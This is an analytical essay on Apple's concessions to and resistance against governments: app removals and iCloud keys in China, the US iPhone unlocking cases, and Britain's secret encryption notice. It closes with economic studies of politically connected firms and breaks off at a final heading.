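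As well as placing orders in China, Apple sent "planeloads" of American engineers to train the workforce, according to Michigan Public's *How Apple turbocharged China's development* (2025), which draws on *Apple in China* (2025), a book by the Financial Times journalist Patrick McGee. An Apple engineer quoted in the book says that "we've trained a whole country" (WBUR, 2025).

McGee puts the number of workers trained since 2008 at 28 million. *Apple in China* (2025), a set of slides about McGee's book from LSTA, a trade association for lenders, gives at least 30 million. These figures probably overstate the transfer of skills. Apple's supplier reports also keep a running total since 2008, which had passed 17 million by 2018, but it counts workers trained in their workplace rights. If McGee's figure comes from that series, many of the 28 million were trained in subjects such as overtime rules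 rather than in manufacturing skills such as precision machining.

The training still mattered, because suppliers used what they learned to serve other customers. Apple left them thin margins and, according to McGee, didn't want any supplier to depend on it for more than about half of its sales, since a design change could then ruin that supplier. So they also sold to Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Lens Technology, for example, has made glass for both iPhones and Chinese phones. Apple's policy made sense for each supplier, but it also helped create competitors to the iPhone.

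### The agreement of 2016

By 2015 Apple made a quarter of its sales, $58.7 billion a year, in Greater China, which its accounts define as the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Chinese officials showed that they could threaten this income. In 2013 state television attacked Apple's warranty terms, and Cook apologised and changed them. In April 2016 regulators closed Apple's book and film stores in China, about six months after the stores had opened.

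Cook made three trips to China that year. In May he and other executives met senior officials at Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, and Apple signed a memorandum with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency (The China Project's *What did Apple get out of its secret, $275 billion China deal* (2021)). The public learned of the memorandum five years later from The Information's *Inside Tim Cook’s Secret $275 Billion Deal with Chinese Authorities*.

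In the 1,250-word memorandum, Apple promised to help Chinese manufacturers develop advanced technology, train skilled workers, use more Chinese components and invest in Chinese technology companies. It also offered $1 billion for a stake in the ride-hailing company Didi (Fortune (2021)). The package was estimated at more than $275 billion over five years, according to internal documents.

That sum is a poor measure of what Apple conceded. It comes to $55 billion a year, which by McGee's account Apple was already investing in China by 2015. If both figures are right and count the same things, Apple had mostly promised to keep investing at the same rate. The China Project lists a pledge to invest "many billions of dollars more", but nobody has published how much more. The money went mainly on machinery and training, according to Open Forum's *How Apple built China*, a review of McGee's book,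 and much of it was the normal cost of making phones rather than investment in the usual sense.

What Apple got in return is also uncertain. TechSpot, summarising the investigation, says the deal followed threats of action against Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store, and was meant to spare Apple the scrutiny that foreign companies usually face. Apple's sales in Greater China fell, then climbed to $74 billion in 2022. But American sanctions had crippled Huawei, Apple's strongest local rival, in the meantime, so the agreement can't be the only cause of the growth. The book and film stores seem never to have reopened.

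### Demands before and after the agreement

The main demands, in order, were these:

| Date | What Apple did in China | Order or request |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Enlarged disputed islands on its Chinese map | Request; officials reportedly threatened to withhold approval of the Apple Watch |
| December 2016 | Removed The New York Times's apps | Notice that they broke local rules |
| July 2017 | Removed most major VPN apps, which get around the firewall | Ministry request, backed by new licensing rules |
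| February 2018 | Moved iCloud data and keys to China | Legal requirement |
| October 2019 | Removed a map that Hong Kong protesters used to track police | Criticism in the party newspaper; no known order from Beijing |
| December 2020 | Removed about 39,000 games in one day | Licensing rule |
| November 2022 | Limited open file-sharing between nearby phones to ten minutes | No known order or request |
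| April 2024 | Removed WhatsApp and Threads; Signal and Telegram also disappeared | Order from the internet regulator, citing national security |
| November 2025 | Removed two gay dating apps, Blued and Finka | Order from the same regulator |
| March 2026 | Cut its App Store fees | Talks with a regulator |

After the US senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy wrote to Cook in October 2017, Apple said it had removed 674 VPN apps that year. The industry ministry had asked for the removals (MacDailyNews (2017)) under regulations requiring government authorisation for such apps (MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple Why VPN Apps Were Removed* (2017)). The request was therefore hard to decline without breaking the law.

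Removing those apps did not satisfy the government, which later demanded the removal of more kinds of app. The New York Times reported in 2021 that over the two years to June 2020 Apple approved 91 percent of Chinese requests to take down apps and removed 1,217, compared with 40 percent and 253 for all other countries combined. Apple said this was because most Chinese requests concerned gambling, pornography and other plainly illegal content.

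Apple's removal of WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese App Store in 2024 shows that complying with a single demand can cost a firm little. The firewall already blocked both apps, so people in China needed a VPN to use them, and Apple lost almost no revenue. Apple said it had to follow local laws even when it disagreed. But the removal closed one of the last ways for users to install the apps without a foreign Apple account.

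Nobody has documented an order from Beijing in two of the cases. Apple approved the Hong Kong map app, then removed it within days, after the People's Daily attacked the company. Apple said people had used the app to ambush police officers. The limit on file-sharing came weeks after a protester hung banners on a Beijing bridge and people spread his slogans from phone to phone. Apple later introduced the same limit worldwide to protect users from unwanted files, so it may also have had ordinary reasons.

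### Who holds the keys to iCloud

The most serious concession concerned iCloud, which stores users' emails, photos and backups. Until 2018 Apple kept the cryptographic keys to Chinese accounts in the United States. Any government that wanted to read one had to go through the American legal system (Nellis and Cadell, 2018, *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*). A new Chinese law required foreign companies to store such data in China. Apple argued that the law should not cover iCloud but was "ultimately unsuccessful" (MacRumors, 2018).

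On 28 February 2018 Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company formed by the government of Guizhou province, took over Apple's iCloud service in mainland China (Dou, *Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Takes Over iCloud in China's Mainland*, 2018). The terms of service gave both Apple and Guizhou-Cloud Big Data access to everything users stored (Israel Defense, *Apple to Hand Chinese iCloud to China's Government-Owned GBCD*, 2018). That July the data moved again, to the servers of state-owned China Telecom, according to MacRumors.

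Apple said that it alone controlled the encryption keys and had built no back door. This probably describes the design correctly, but in 2021 The New York Times found that the keys sat in a data centre run by the Chinese company's staff. Security experts told the paper that Apple would find it very hard to stop the government from getting the data. In the years before the move, Apple reported giving the Chinese authorities the contents of no accounts. It reported doing so in nine cases between the move and mid-2020, and challenging three other requests. This small total may not include data that officials obtained through the Chinese operator.

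The sequence is unusually clear in this case because the state had a law and Apple objected to it. The company lost the argument and complied within months.

### Apple's defence and what it kept

In the summer of 2017 Cook said that he would rather not remove the VPN apps but had to follow the law, and that he hoped the restrictions would ease. That December he told a conference in Guangzhou that a company should take part because "nothing ever changes from the sideline". He hoped some of the removed apps would come back. The apps didn't come back, and the restrictions grew.

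*About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China* (2017), by GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, asked whether access to information had improved in the decade since Apple entered the market, and it clearly had not. Access might have been worse without Apple, but the company has offered no example of a restriction that its presence softened.

The stronger part of the defence is that Apple sells iPhones with the same encryption in China as elsewhere. An iPhone encrypts its stored data with a key that depends on the owner's passcode and a chip inside the phone, so neither Apple nor the police can simply read a locked one. Apple's messaging service also still encrypts conversations from end to end. A Chinese company would find it harder than Apple would to refuse a secret request to weaken such features.

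iCloud backups and the App Store both reduce the benefit. Many users back up their phones to iCloud, and anyone who has the iCloud keys can read the messages in a standard backup. In 2022 Apple announced an option that leaves those keys with the user and said that it expected to offer it in China, but few people anywhere change such settings. Android owners can install an app from a file, whereas iPhone owners in China can get apps almost only from Apple's store. Apple's control of the store helps keep out malicious software, but it also lets an official make an app unavailable to every iPhone owner in China with a single letter to Apple.

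Apple has also received some favourable treatment. A 2016 rule required a licence for every paid game, and Chinese app stores enforced it long before Apple did in 2020. That year, state media named Apple as a possible target for the "unreliable entity" list, China's blacklist of foreign companies, but Apple never appeared on it. The American chipmaker Micron, which employed far fewer people in China, lost part of its market there because of a security ruling in 2023.

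China's lenient treatment of Apple had limits. In September 2023 newspapers reported that central government agencies had told staff to stop using iPhones at work. In 2025 regulators delayed the iPhone Air, which has no physical SIM card slot, until late October. Capital Brief reports that Apple's sales in Greater China fell 3.6 percent to $14.5 billion that quarter, and Cook called the delay the "primary reason" sales missed expectations.

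Apple could also refuse when the pressure came from someone other than a regulator. In 2021 it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users. A state-backed advertising association promoted a method of tracking users without permission, and large Chinese companies tested it. Apple warned developers and blocked updates to some apps that used the method, and no retaliation became public. The refusal protected Apple's own product, and the association could not revoke anyone's licence.

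### Whether any rule changed

No published account shows Apple persuading China to drop or soften a censorship rule. Changes to a 2015 counterterrorism law come closer to showing influence. The draft would have made technology companies give the government their encryption keys and install back doors. The final version, passed that December, dropped those clauses and instead required companies to give investigators "technical support." But President Obama had complained to Xi Jinping about the draft, and American business groups had lobbied against it, so Apple's part is impossible to isolate.

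The other decision came in October 2025, when the industry ministry allowed China's three mobile operators to offer electronic SIMs on phones, days before the iPhone Air went on sale. Apple's product was probably one reason for the timing. But Chinese phone makers and operators wanted the change too, and it was convenient for customers without loosening censorship.

### Artificial intelligence and fees in 2026

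Apple again needed permission to offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. China restricts foreign AI, so Apple had to work with Chinese partners (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026)). The internet regulator registered Apple's own service in July 2026. A release with Alibaba's Qwen models is due in December, more than two years after the features' debut, and without the newest Siri (China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026)). In November Apple added a page where developers declare that their AI apps comply with Chinese rules, so it now collects the paperwork for another licensing system (TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026)).

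On 15 March 2026 Apple cut its commission in China from 30 to 25 percent on most app purchases, and from 15 to 12 percent for small developers. It said the change came after "discussions with the Chinese regulator" (*Lower App Store Fees in China* (2026)). Caixin's *Apple to Cut App Store Commissions in China Amid Scrutiny* (2026) noted that Apple had made similar cuts in the United States, Europe and Japan, so Chinese pressure was part of a wider trend.

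That month the party newspaper still criticised Apple as monopolistic, days before Cook praised Chinese developers at a forum in Beijing (Fortune (2026)). In June, 48 developers complained to the competition regulator that Apple had not kept its promise to lower fees (Mendes (2026), *Chinese developers file antitrust complaint against Apple over App Store fees*). They asked the regulator to investigate and punish the company (Deng (2026), *Apple faces new antitrust complaint over ‘unfair’ App Store fees in China*).

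### How well the obsolescing bargain fits

Zhengzhou's subsidies, the training of suppliers and the growing list of removals all fit Vernon's theory. But Apple still owns its Chinese sales business outright, so its bargain has hardly worsened by Kobrin's measure, the share of a subsidiary that the parent owns. Revenue from Greater China has also grown, rising 38 percent from a year earlier to $25.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*) and 21 percent to $17.5 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026)).

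Apple also has less property in China that the state could threaten to seize than one might expect. It reported long-lived assets there of $13.3 billion in 2018. By 2025 the figure was $3.6 billion out of $49.8 billion worldwide, according to the extract in edgar.tools' *Segment Information and Geographic Data*. Apple is tied to China by its investment in a network of suppliers and trained people. Apple never owned this network, so China doesn't need to expropriate it, and Apple can't take it along if it leaves.

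Apple's leverage comes from what China would lose without it. In 2017 the company claimed to have created or supported 4.8 million jobs in China, 2.5 times its American total (24/7 Wall St.'s *Apple Supports 4.8 Million Jobs in China, More Than Double US Total* (2017)). Apple's count is generous, as nearly three quarters of the American jobs came from the market for apps. Developers in China made 4 trillion yuan ($597 billion) of sales through Apple's system in 2025, according to a study reported in China Daily's *Chinese developers boost Apple App Store* (2026). Earlier studies by one of the firms behind that study counted purchases made through apps, such as taxi rides and groceries, most of which people could have made on another phone. The factory jobs are a more convincing source of leverage.

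These assets give officials a good reason not to ban the iPhone. They do much less for Apple's users, because officials know Apple would never close its Chinese business over one messaging app. In 2017 Cook told a Chinese magazine "We're here to stay" (MacRumors, *Tim Cook Hails China Investment, Says Apple 'Here to Stay'* (2017)), which in Hirschman's terms gave up the threat of exit. Apple has no trouble getting access to officials. Cook visited China about 20 times in 15 years as chief executive, and he met Guangdong's governor in October 2026, after becoming executive chairman (Chi (2026), in *Tim Cook visits Guangzhou as Apple’s executive chairman*).

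### India and Vietnam

Protests and a lockdown in Zhengzhou in late 2022 deprived Apple of much of its Christmas supply of high-end iPhones, and American tariffs in 2025 gave it another reason to spread production to other countries. In May 2025, Cook said most iPhones sold in the United States that quarter would come from India, and nearly all iPads, Macs and watches sold there would come from Vietnam. India made about a fifth of all iPhones in the year to March 2025, according to Bloomberg.

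This gives Apple a better alternative to Chinese production for its sales outside China, though the improvement is smaller than the share suggests because many of the parts still come from Chinese suppliers. The iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone and among its hardest to make, is assembled only at Foxconn's factories in China (Zhang 2026, *Apple's iPhone Duo exclusively assembled in C. China's Henan*). China can also slow Apple's efforts to move production elsewhere. In 2025 reporters found that Chinese authorities were holding up machinery and engineers bound for India, and Foxconn recalled hundreds of Chinese staff from its Indian plants.

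Moving production to India also reduces what China would lose if Apple left. In the first section's worked example, the official would press Apple only if the chance of departure was below about 27 percent. If half of the 80 that the state stood to lose has already moved to India, that threshold rises to about 43 percent. Apple can more easily refuse demands after moving production, but its threat to leave must be more convincing to get the same restraint.

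India has also made demands of phone makers. In late 2025 its telecoms ministry ordered them to install a state security app on every new phone. Apple signaled that it would not comply, and the ministry withdrew the order within days. Opposition politicians and privacy groups had also objected loudly, which was far safer to do in India than in China.

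## Apple and encryption in the United States and Britain, 2008 to 2026

Apple's disputes with the American and British governments, like its dispute over iCloud in China, are about cryptographic keys. Nobody can read encrypted data without the right key, so what Apple can give the police depends on which keys it has kept.

### Who holds the keys

| Where the data is | Who can unlock it | What Apple can give the police |
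|---|---|---|
| Locked iPhone with iOS 7 or earlier | The owner, and Apple by getting around the passcode | Much of what is on the phone |
| Locked iPhone with iOS 8 (2014) or later | The owner | Nothing from the phone, unless Apple writes software to weaken the lock |
| iCloud with ordinary protection | The owner and Apple | Backups, photos, notes and most other content |
| iCloud with Advanced Data Protection (ADP) | The owner, for most content | Mail, contacts and calendars |

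iOS is the iPhone's operating system. The encryption that keeps Apple out of a locked phone has covered nearly all the data on it since iOS 8.

Apple keeps the keys to ordinary iCloud data in its own data centres. ADP, an optional setting, leaves most of those keys only on the user's devices. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that Apple then can't help users who lose access to their accounts. To regain access, they need the device passcode, a recovery key, or a recovery contact chosen in advance.

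### More than 70 phones

The earliest known order to Apple dates from 2008, when investigators in Watertown, New York, wanted to unlock an iPhone in a child sexual abuse case. Apple asked for a court order and helped prosecutors write it, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted by 9to5Mac. It then took the phone to California and bypassed the passcode while a state police investigator watched, according to AppleInsider. By late 2015 Apple had given this kind of help at least 70 times.

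The orders relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue any further orders they need to carry out their existing ones. The government reasoned that a judge who had issued a warrant to search a phone could also order Apple to help with the search. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, later found dozens of cases since 2008 in which the government had used the act to make technology companies help unlock devices.

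Apple was more careful than the telegraph companies had been, since it opened one suspect's phone at a time, with a judge's approval for each search. There is no sign that Apple got or expected anything in return. The work took little effort, and some of the crimes were horrific.

### The New York case

In June 2014 federal drug agents arrested Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer in Queens, and seized his iPhone, which ran iOS 7. A year later they got a warrant to search it but could not get past the passcode. Apple gave its usual answer that it would unlock the phone if a court ordered it to, and it supplied technical wording for the order.

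In their October 2015 application for the order, prosecutors told the court that Apple had complied with such orders before. In at least one earlier application, they had also pointed out that Apple suggested the wording. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked for Apple's views before deciding whether to sign. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016) recounts that Apple's first reply dealt only with how much work the order would involve, and that he then asked Apple whether the order would be legal. Apple's resistance to unlocking orders therefore began partly because a judge had asked for its opinion.

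Feng pleaded guilty that month, but prosecutors persisted because the phone might identify other dealers. In a letter of 17 February 2016, Zwillinger (2016), a lawyer for Apple, listed nine other orders and requests the company had received while the case was pending. They covered twelve devices, and Apple had objected to every order that had reached it.

The US government cited Apple's past compliance to support a new order and dismissed the company's change of position as "concern with public relations". It also argued that an American company could not complain of harm to its reputation from being seen to help its own government.

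Orenstein ruled for Apple on 29 February 2016. He accepted that Apple had once "routinely voiced no objection", and he called the government's displeasure "as understandable as it is vehement", but he found no reason to doubt that Apple's new view was sincere, even if late. He also counted against the government the 70 earlier orders through which it had obtained Apple's help. Unlocking one old phone was not a substantial burden, but the government had a dozen more cases pending and clearly meant to go on, so he weighed the burden of the whole series.

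Orenstein's main reason, which was unrelated to Apple's past, was that Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so, and that the All Writs Act could not fill the gap. On the day prosecutors applied for the Feng order, the FBI's director, James Comey, had told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation. Orenstein also asked whether a court could use the same power to make a drug company supply drugs for executions against its conscience. The government answered that this would depend on the facts, and he took this as a sign that its theory had no limit.

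The government appealed on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. It dropped the case in April, after someone gave investigators the passcode. No higher court reviewed Orenstein's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

### San Bernardino

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county government, had given him for work. Apple handed over the iCloud backups it had, the last of which was from October. The phone might have made a newer backup if the county had not reset the account's password at the FBI's request.

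The phone ran iOS 9, so Apple could not copy its contents as it had with older models. The FBI wanted to guess the passcode, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it made users wait longer and longer between attempts. Without those two features, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours, since an iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check each one.

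On 16 February 2016 a federal court in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the obstacles. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature. In the earlier cases Apple had used its existing abilities, but here, as Orenstein put it, the government wanted Apple to create "a brand new product" that made its existing products less useful.

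Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order. Tim Cook told customers in an open letter that the software was too dangerous to create. The government replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and make it work only on Farook's phone. That would have limited the technical risk. But with a dozen similar cases pending, a ruling against Apple would still have encouraged other judges to issue the same order, and Comey acknowledged to Congress that other courts would look to the decision.

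In its application, quoted by Sanchez, the government had told the court that "the assistance sought can only be provided by Apple". On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later the FBI had unlocked it, and the government asked the court to withdraw the order. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

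Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later worried that colleagues had let her and Comey mislead Congress about what the bureau could do. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), found that Comey's testimony was accurate because the FBI had no way into the phone when he gave it. But the bureau had organised its search for a method poorly. The head of its hacking unit said that nobody had asked him for help, and he began calling contractors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He already knew that one contractor was almost 90 percent of the way to a method. That contractor demonstrated the method to the FBI on 20 March.

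The FBI's hacking chief recalled that the head of the unit in charge of the phone "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not go on. Hess said the bureau had seen the phone as "the poster child case" in its campaign for access to encrypted devices. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, concluded that the FBI had cared more about a legal precedent than about the phone. This is partly right, since at least one manager plainly wanted the precedent, but the bureau wasn't hiding a way to unlock the phone, and its leaders believed their staff had tried everything.

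The FBI got into the phone without Apple, as the first step of the seat-at-the-table argument implies, but Apple's refusal made access slower, more expensive and less certain. Comey said the FBI's method worked only on a narrow range of phones, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later said it cost $900,000. Other companies have since sold unlocking tools to many American police forces, while Apple has closed some of the weaknesses the tools relied on.

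### The backups Apple did not encrypt

While Apple fought demands to unlock phones, it kept giving authorities iCloud data. In January 2020 Reuters reported that American authorities had obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases in the first half of 2019, covering about 6,000 accounts. Reuters also reported, citing six people, that Apple had planned to encrypt backups so that it could no longer read them, but had dropped the plan about two years earlier, after the FBI objected.

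If Apple acted because the FBI objected, it made a real concession by giving up a product it wanted to offer. The evidence for that motive is mixed. One former employee told Reuters that the company did not want to provoke the FBI any further, but another thought it might have worried about customers locking themselves out of their data, and Reuters could not determine the reason. In October 2018, after the reported decision, Cook told Der Spiegel that Apple kept a key because some users lost theirs, and that he expected this to change. Apple may therefore have postponed the plan rather than abandoned it.

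The delay earned Apple little goodwill. The month Reuters published its story, Attorney General William Barr publicly complained that Apple was not helping the FBI open two phones belonging to a gunman who had attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple had already handed over the gunman's iCloud data. President Trump complained that the company would not unlock criminals' phones even though his administration was helping it on trade. The FBI opened the phones without Apple a few months later.

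Apple announced Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in December 2022 and began offering it outside the United States the next month. The FBI said it was deeply concerned, but Congress did not restrict the feature. ADP is off unless a user turns it on, so Apple can presumably still read most people's backups.

### The British notice

Britain has the kind of law that Orenstein found missing in the United States. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice if a senior judge serving as a commissioner approves it. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. The police still need a warrant or other authorisation to see anyone's data.

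Apple had said that it would rather withdraw services from Britain than weaken their security, as Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* notes. Apple also objected in 2023 when the government proposed to strengthen the rules on notices, but Parliament passed the changes in 2024.

The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, and The Washington Post reported it on 7 February. The notice would have let the government access the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

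Later that February Apple stopped letting people in Britain turn on ADP and told existing users that they would have to turn it off. It repeated that "we have never built a backdoor or master key" (quoted in The Record). By November 2026 it had set no deadline for existing users. Apple cannot turn the feature off for them because only a user's own devices can change the setting, as a writer on the subject explained in a comment below Schneier (2026), *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*.

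Apple had kept its word about withdrawing a service, but the withdrawal also gave the British government much of what it wanted. New customers in Britain could store their backups and photos only under keys that Apple held and could use when served with a warrant. Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple effectively complied as far as British users were concerned. Apple still refused to weaken the feature for everyone else.

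### Help from Washington

Apple could not talk about the notice, but American politicians criticised it publicly. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of it, and Trump said the demand was like something you hear about in China. In July a British official told the Financial Times that the vice president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data.

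The retreat was only partial. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing the Home Office to give way. The new order reportedly covered only British users, though it is unclear whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. That October the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) sets out most of this history.

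If these reports are right, the British government changed a decision under pressure from an ally, and nothing suggests that Apple's years of helping British police played any part. Apple's standing in Washington might have helped. Cook had visited the White House two weeks before Gabbard's announcement and raised the company's promised American investment to $600 billion. But American officials had their own reason to act, because the first notice affected American citizens and members of Congress from both parties had asked them to step in. They also seem to have stopped pressing once the demand no longer reached Americans, and Apple's British customers were left without ADP.

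The British government also controlled whom Apple could talk to about the challenge. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the vice president and their staff but had prohibited the company from discussing the details with Congress.

### The judgment of November 2026

The British government had tried to keep even the existence of Apple's first case secret, but Singh and Johnson (2025) refused to allow this in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals separately challenged the government's powers. Apple filed its second claim in July 2026, and Liberty (2026) made it public in August.

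The government still maintained that confirming or denying that Apple had received a notice would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had not shown this, and confirmed that Apple had received one. The judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about it. The Home Office said it had looked into the leaks without identifying anyone, but it did not describe those inquiries to the tribunal (Stanciuc 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Apple's permission to brief American officials also counted against the policy of silence (Crane 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

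The contents of the notice remain secret. The judges agreed that publishing everything would harm national security, and they will decide later which details can be released. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect to agree on a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. The first is whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the second is whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, a company in Britain could probably offer a design in which it never holds the encryption keys. If Apple loses, the government could in effect rule out such designs without a vote in Parliament on any particular product.

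### Habit or duty

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so", according to Martin. This is fair for customers with ordinary iCloud protection, whose keys Apple has always held, but misleading for anyone who turned on ADP, because Apple would have to regain an ability it had given up.

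Critics of cooperation can read the statement as proof that Apple's past help became the baseline for what governments could compel it to do. Because Apple had held the keys for years and used them whenever a court asked, its decision to give them up looked like taking something away from the police. The American government had argued similarly in New York, where it cited Apple's record of helping when it asked for one more order. The government would have to tell a company that had never held its users' keys to build something new, which is harder to present as a modest request.

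But the British government's legal power doesn't depend on past help, since the 2016 act would let the Home Secretary serve a notice on a company that had never assisted anyone. In New York, Apple's record of helping did not bind it, and Orenstein used that record in the company's favour. Past help did not create the power either government claimed, though it gave both an argument and may have made officials more confident of getting their way.

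The other reading is that lawful help is a duty that elected governments may define. The spokesperson said that decisions about public safety do not belong "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Apple accepts part of this, and told Orenstein that it would obey a lawful order to open Feng's phone. Orenstein wrote that a legislature is free to make private citizens and companies help the police, but objected that Congress had not done so. Britain's Parliament has passed such a law.

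This account better explains where the power comes from, but the government has made it harder to defend. Ministers asked people to trust an elected government's decision while refusing to tell their representatives that it had made one. Earlier in 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, declined to answer a question in Parliament about the notice. The first notice also reportedly covered people around the world who have no vote in Britain. Parliament's general permission doesn't settle whether this particular notice was lawful, which the tribunal will consider in 2027.

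On either reading, Apple's years of help did not give it a say in the decision. The British government knew how much Apple was helping when it issued the notice.

### What refusal cost and won

Refusing did Apple little harm in the United States. Trump, then a candidate for president, called for a boycott of the company in February 2016, and in a Pew poll that month 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock Farook's phone, while 38 percent said it should not. No agency is known to have punished Apple. When Yahoo resisted in 2008, the government sought fines that would double every week, but it withdrew from the San Bernardino case before any court could penalise Apple.

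In return, Apple avoided a precedent that would have let judges order it to break its own security. It could then keep making its phones more secure and, from 2022, offer Advanced Data Protection. But neither case reached an appeals court, so another administration could try the same argument.

In Britain the harm fell mainly on customers, who lost the option of storing data that Apple can't read. Apple gave up one feature and kept its business. Its gains there came from going to court, where it won two rulings against the government's secrecy. As of late November 2026, new iPhone owners in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

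## What studies of politically connected firms measured, 2001 to 2026

The earlier sections cover only companies whose dealings with governments became public. Economists have tried to avoid this selection bias by studying hundreds or thousands of firms at once. They call a firm politically connected if, for example, its owner or a director holds office, it gives money to a politician, or it belongs to a ruler's family or friends. They then check whether connected firms do better than similar unconnected firms.

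### Rumours about Suharto's health

President Suharto ruled Indonesia for about three decades, and companies belonging to his children and friends grew large. They might have owed this to him or been well run. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman used news about Suharto's health to separate these explanations. If investors believed that a company depended on Suharto, its shares should have fallen more than other shares whenever they heard that he was ill.

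A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the 25 largest business groups from one to five by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups owned 79 listed companies. Fisman searched the news and found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about the Indonesian president's health reached the stock market. The more dependent companies had lower share returns in all six. In the July 1996 episode, each additional point on the scale was associated with a return 0.95 percentage points lower.

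These rumours only raised the chance that Suharto would lose power, so Fisman had to estimate the effect of his sudden death. He found that the gap per step widened by 0.28 points for each 1 percent fall in the whole market. Investment bankers told him that the market would probably drop 20 percent if Suharto died suddenly, which implies a gap of 0.19 + (20 × 0.28), or about 5.8 points per step. The gap would be about 23 points between the most and least dependent companies, which were four steps apart.

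The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. By Fisman's equation, even the July 1996 gap corresponds to a market fall of less than 3 percent, so he extrapolated far beyond his data, as he acknowledged. He could not check the estimate against Suharto's resignation in May 1998, because a currency collapse and riots were moving share prices at the same time. He did test whether dependent companies were just more sensitive to bad news, and found that a company's dependence on Suharto made no difference to its returns when the government floated the currency in August 1997.

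### Connected firms in 47 countries

Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) measured how common political connections were among firms around the world. It counted a firm as connected if a controlling shareholder or top officer had ties to the national parliament or government. An early version covered more than 20,000 firms and found 541 with connections, which made up close to 8 percent of the world's stock market value, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003). Connections were more common in corrupt countries and rarer where rules limited what officials could do. Share prices rose significantly when a firm announced a new connection.

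*The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2007) reported that connected firms also had more debt and larger market shares than other firms, but performed worse on accounting measures. One explanation Faccio gave is that struggling companies seek connections in the hope of relief. The poor performance may therefore have come before the connection, which makes a simple comparison hard to interpret. Fisman had also noted that a firm may spend what it gains from a connection on keeping it, so its profits could look ordinary even if the state was doing it large favours.

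### Seats in China's parliament

The study that comes closest to directly testing what a firm gains from a seat in government concerns the National People's Congress, China's parliament. The Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, meets in full for a week or two each year, and has never voted down a government bill. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, found that more than 500 deputies were chief executives of companies.

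Truex studied the listed companies among these during the parliament's 2008 to 2012 term. Companies whose chiefs win seats are unusual to begin with, so he used a method called entropy balancing. It weighted the companies without seats so that their average finances before the term matched those of the companies with seats. He then compared how the two groups changed over time.

A seat in China's National People's Congress was worth an extra 1.5 percentage points a year in returns and 3 to 4 percentage points in operating profit margin. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan would make 30 to 40 million yuan more in operating profit each year. Truex traced the gain mainly to a "reputation boost" and not necessarily to formal influence on policy. Investors and business partners seem to treat a seat as a sign that a company is in good standing.

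The method can match companies only on characteristics a researcher can observe. If the party gave seats to companies it already planned to help, part of the measured gain would have come without the seat. Still, Truex's result fits the difference between access and influence rather well. The companies profited from being seen to have access, and the study gives little reason to think their chiefs changed any law.

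### What share prices leave out

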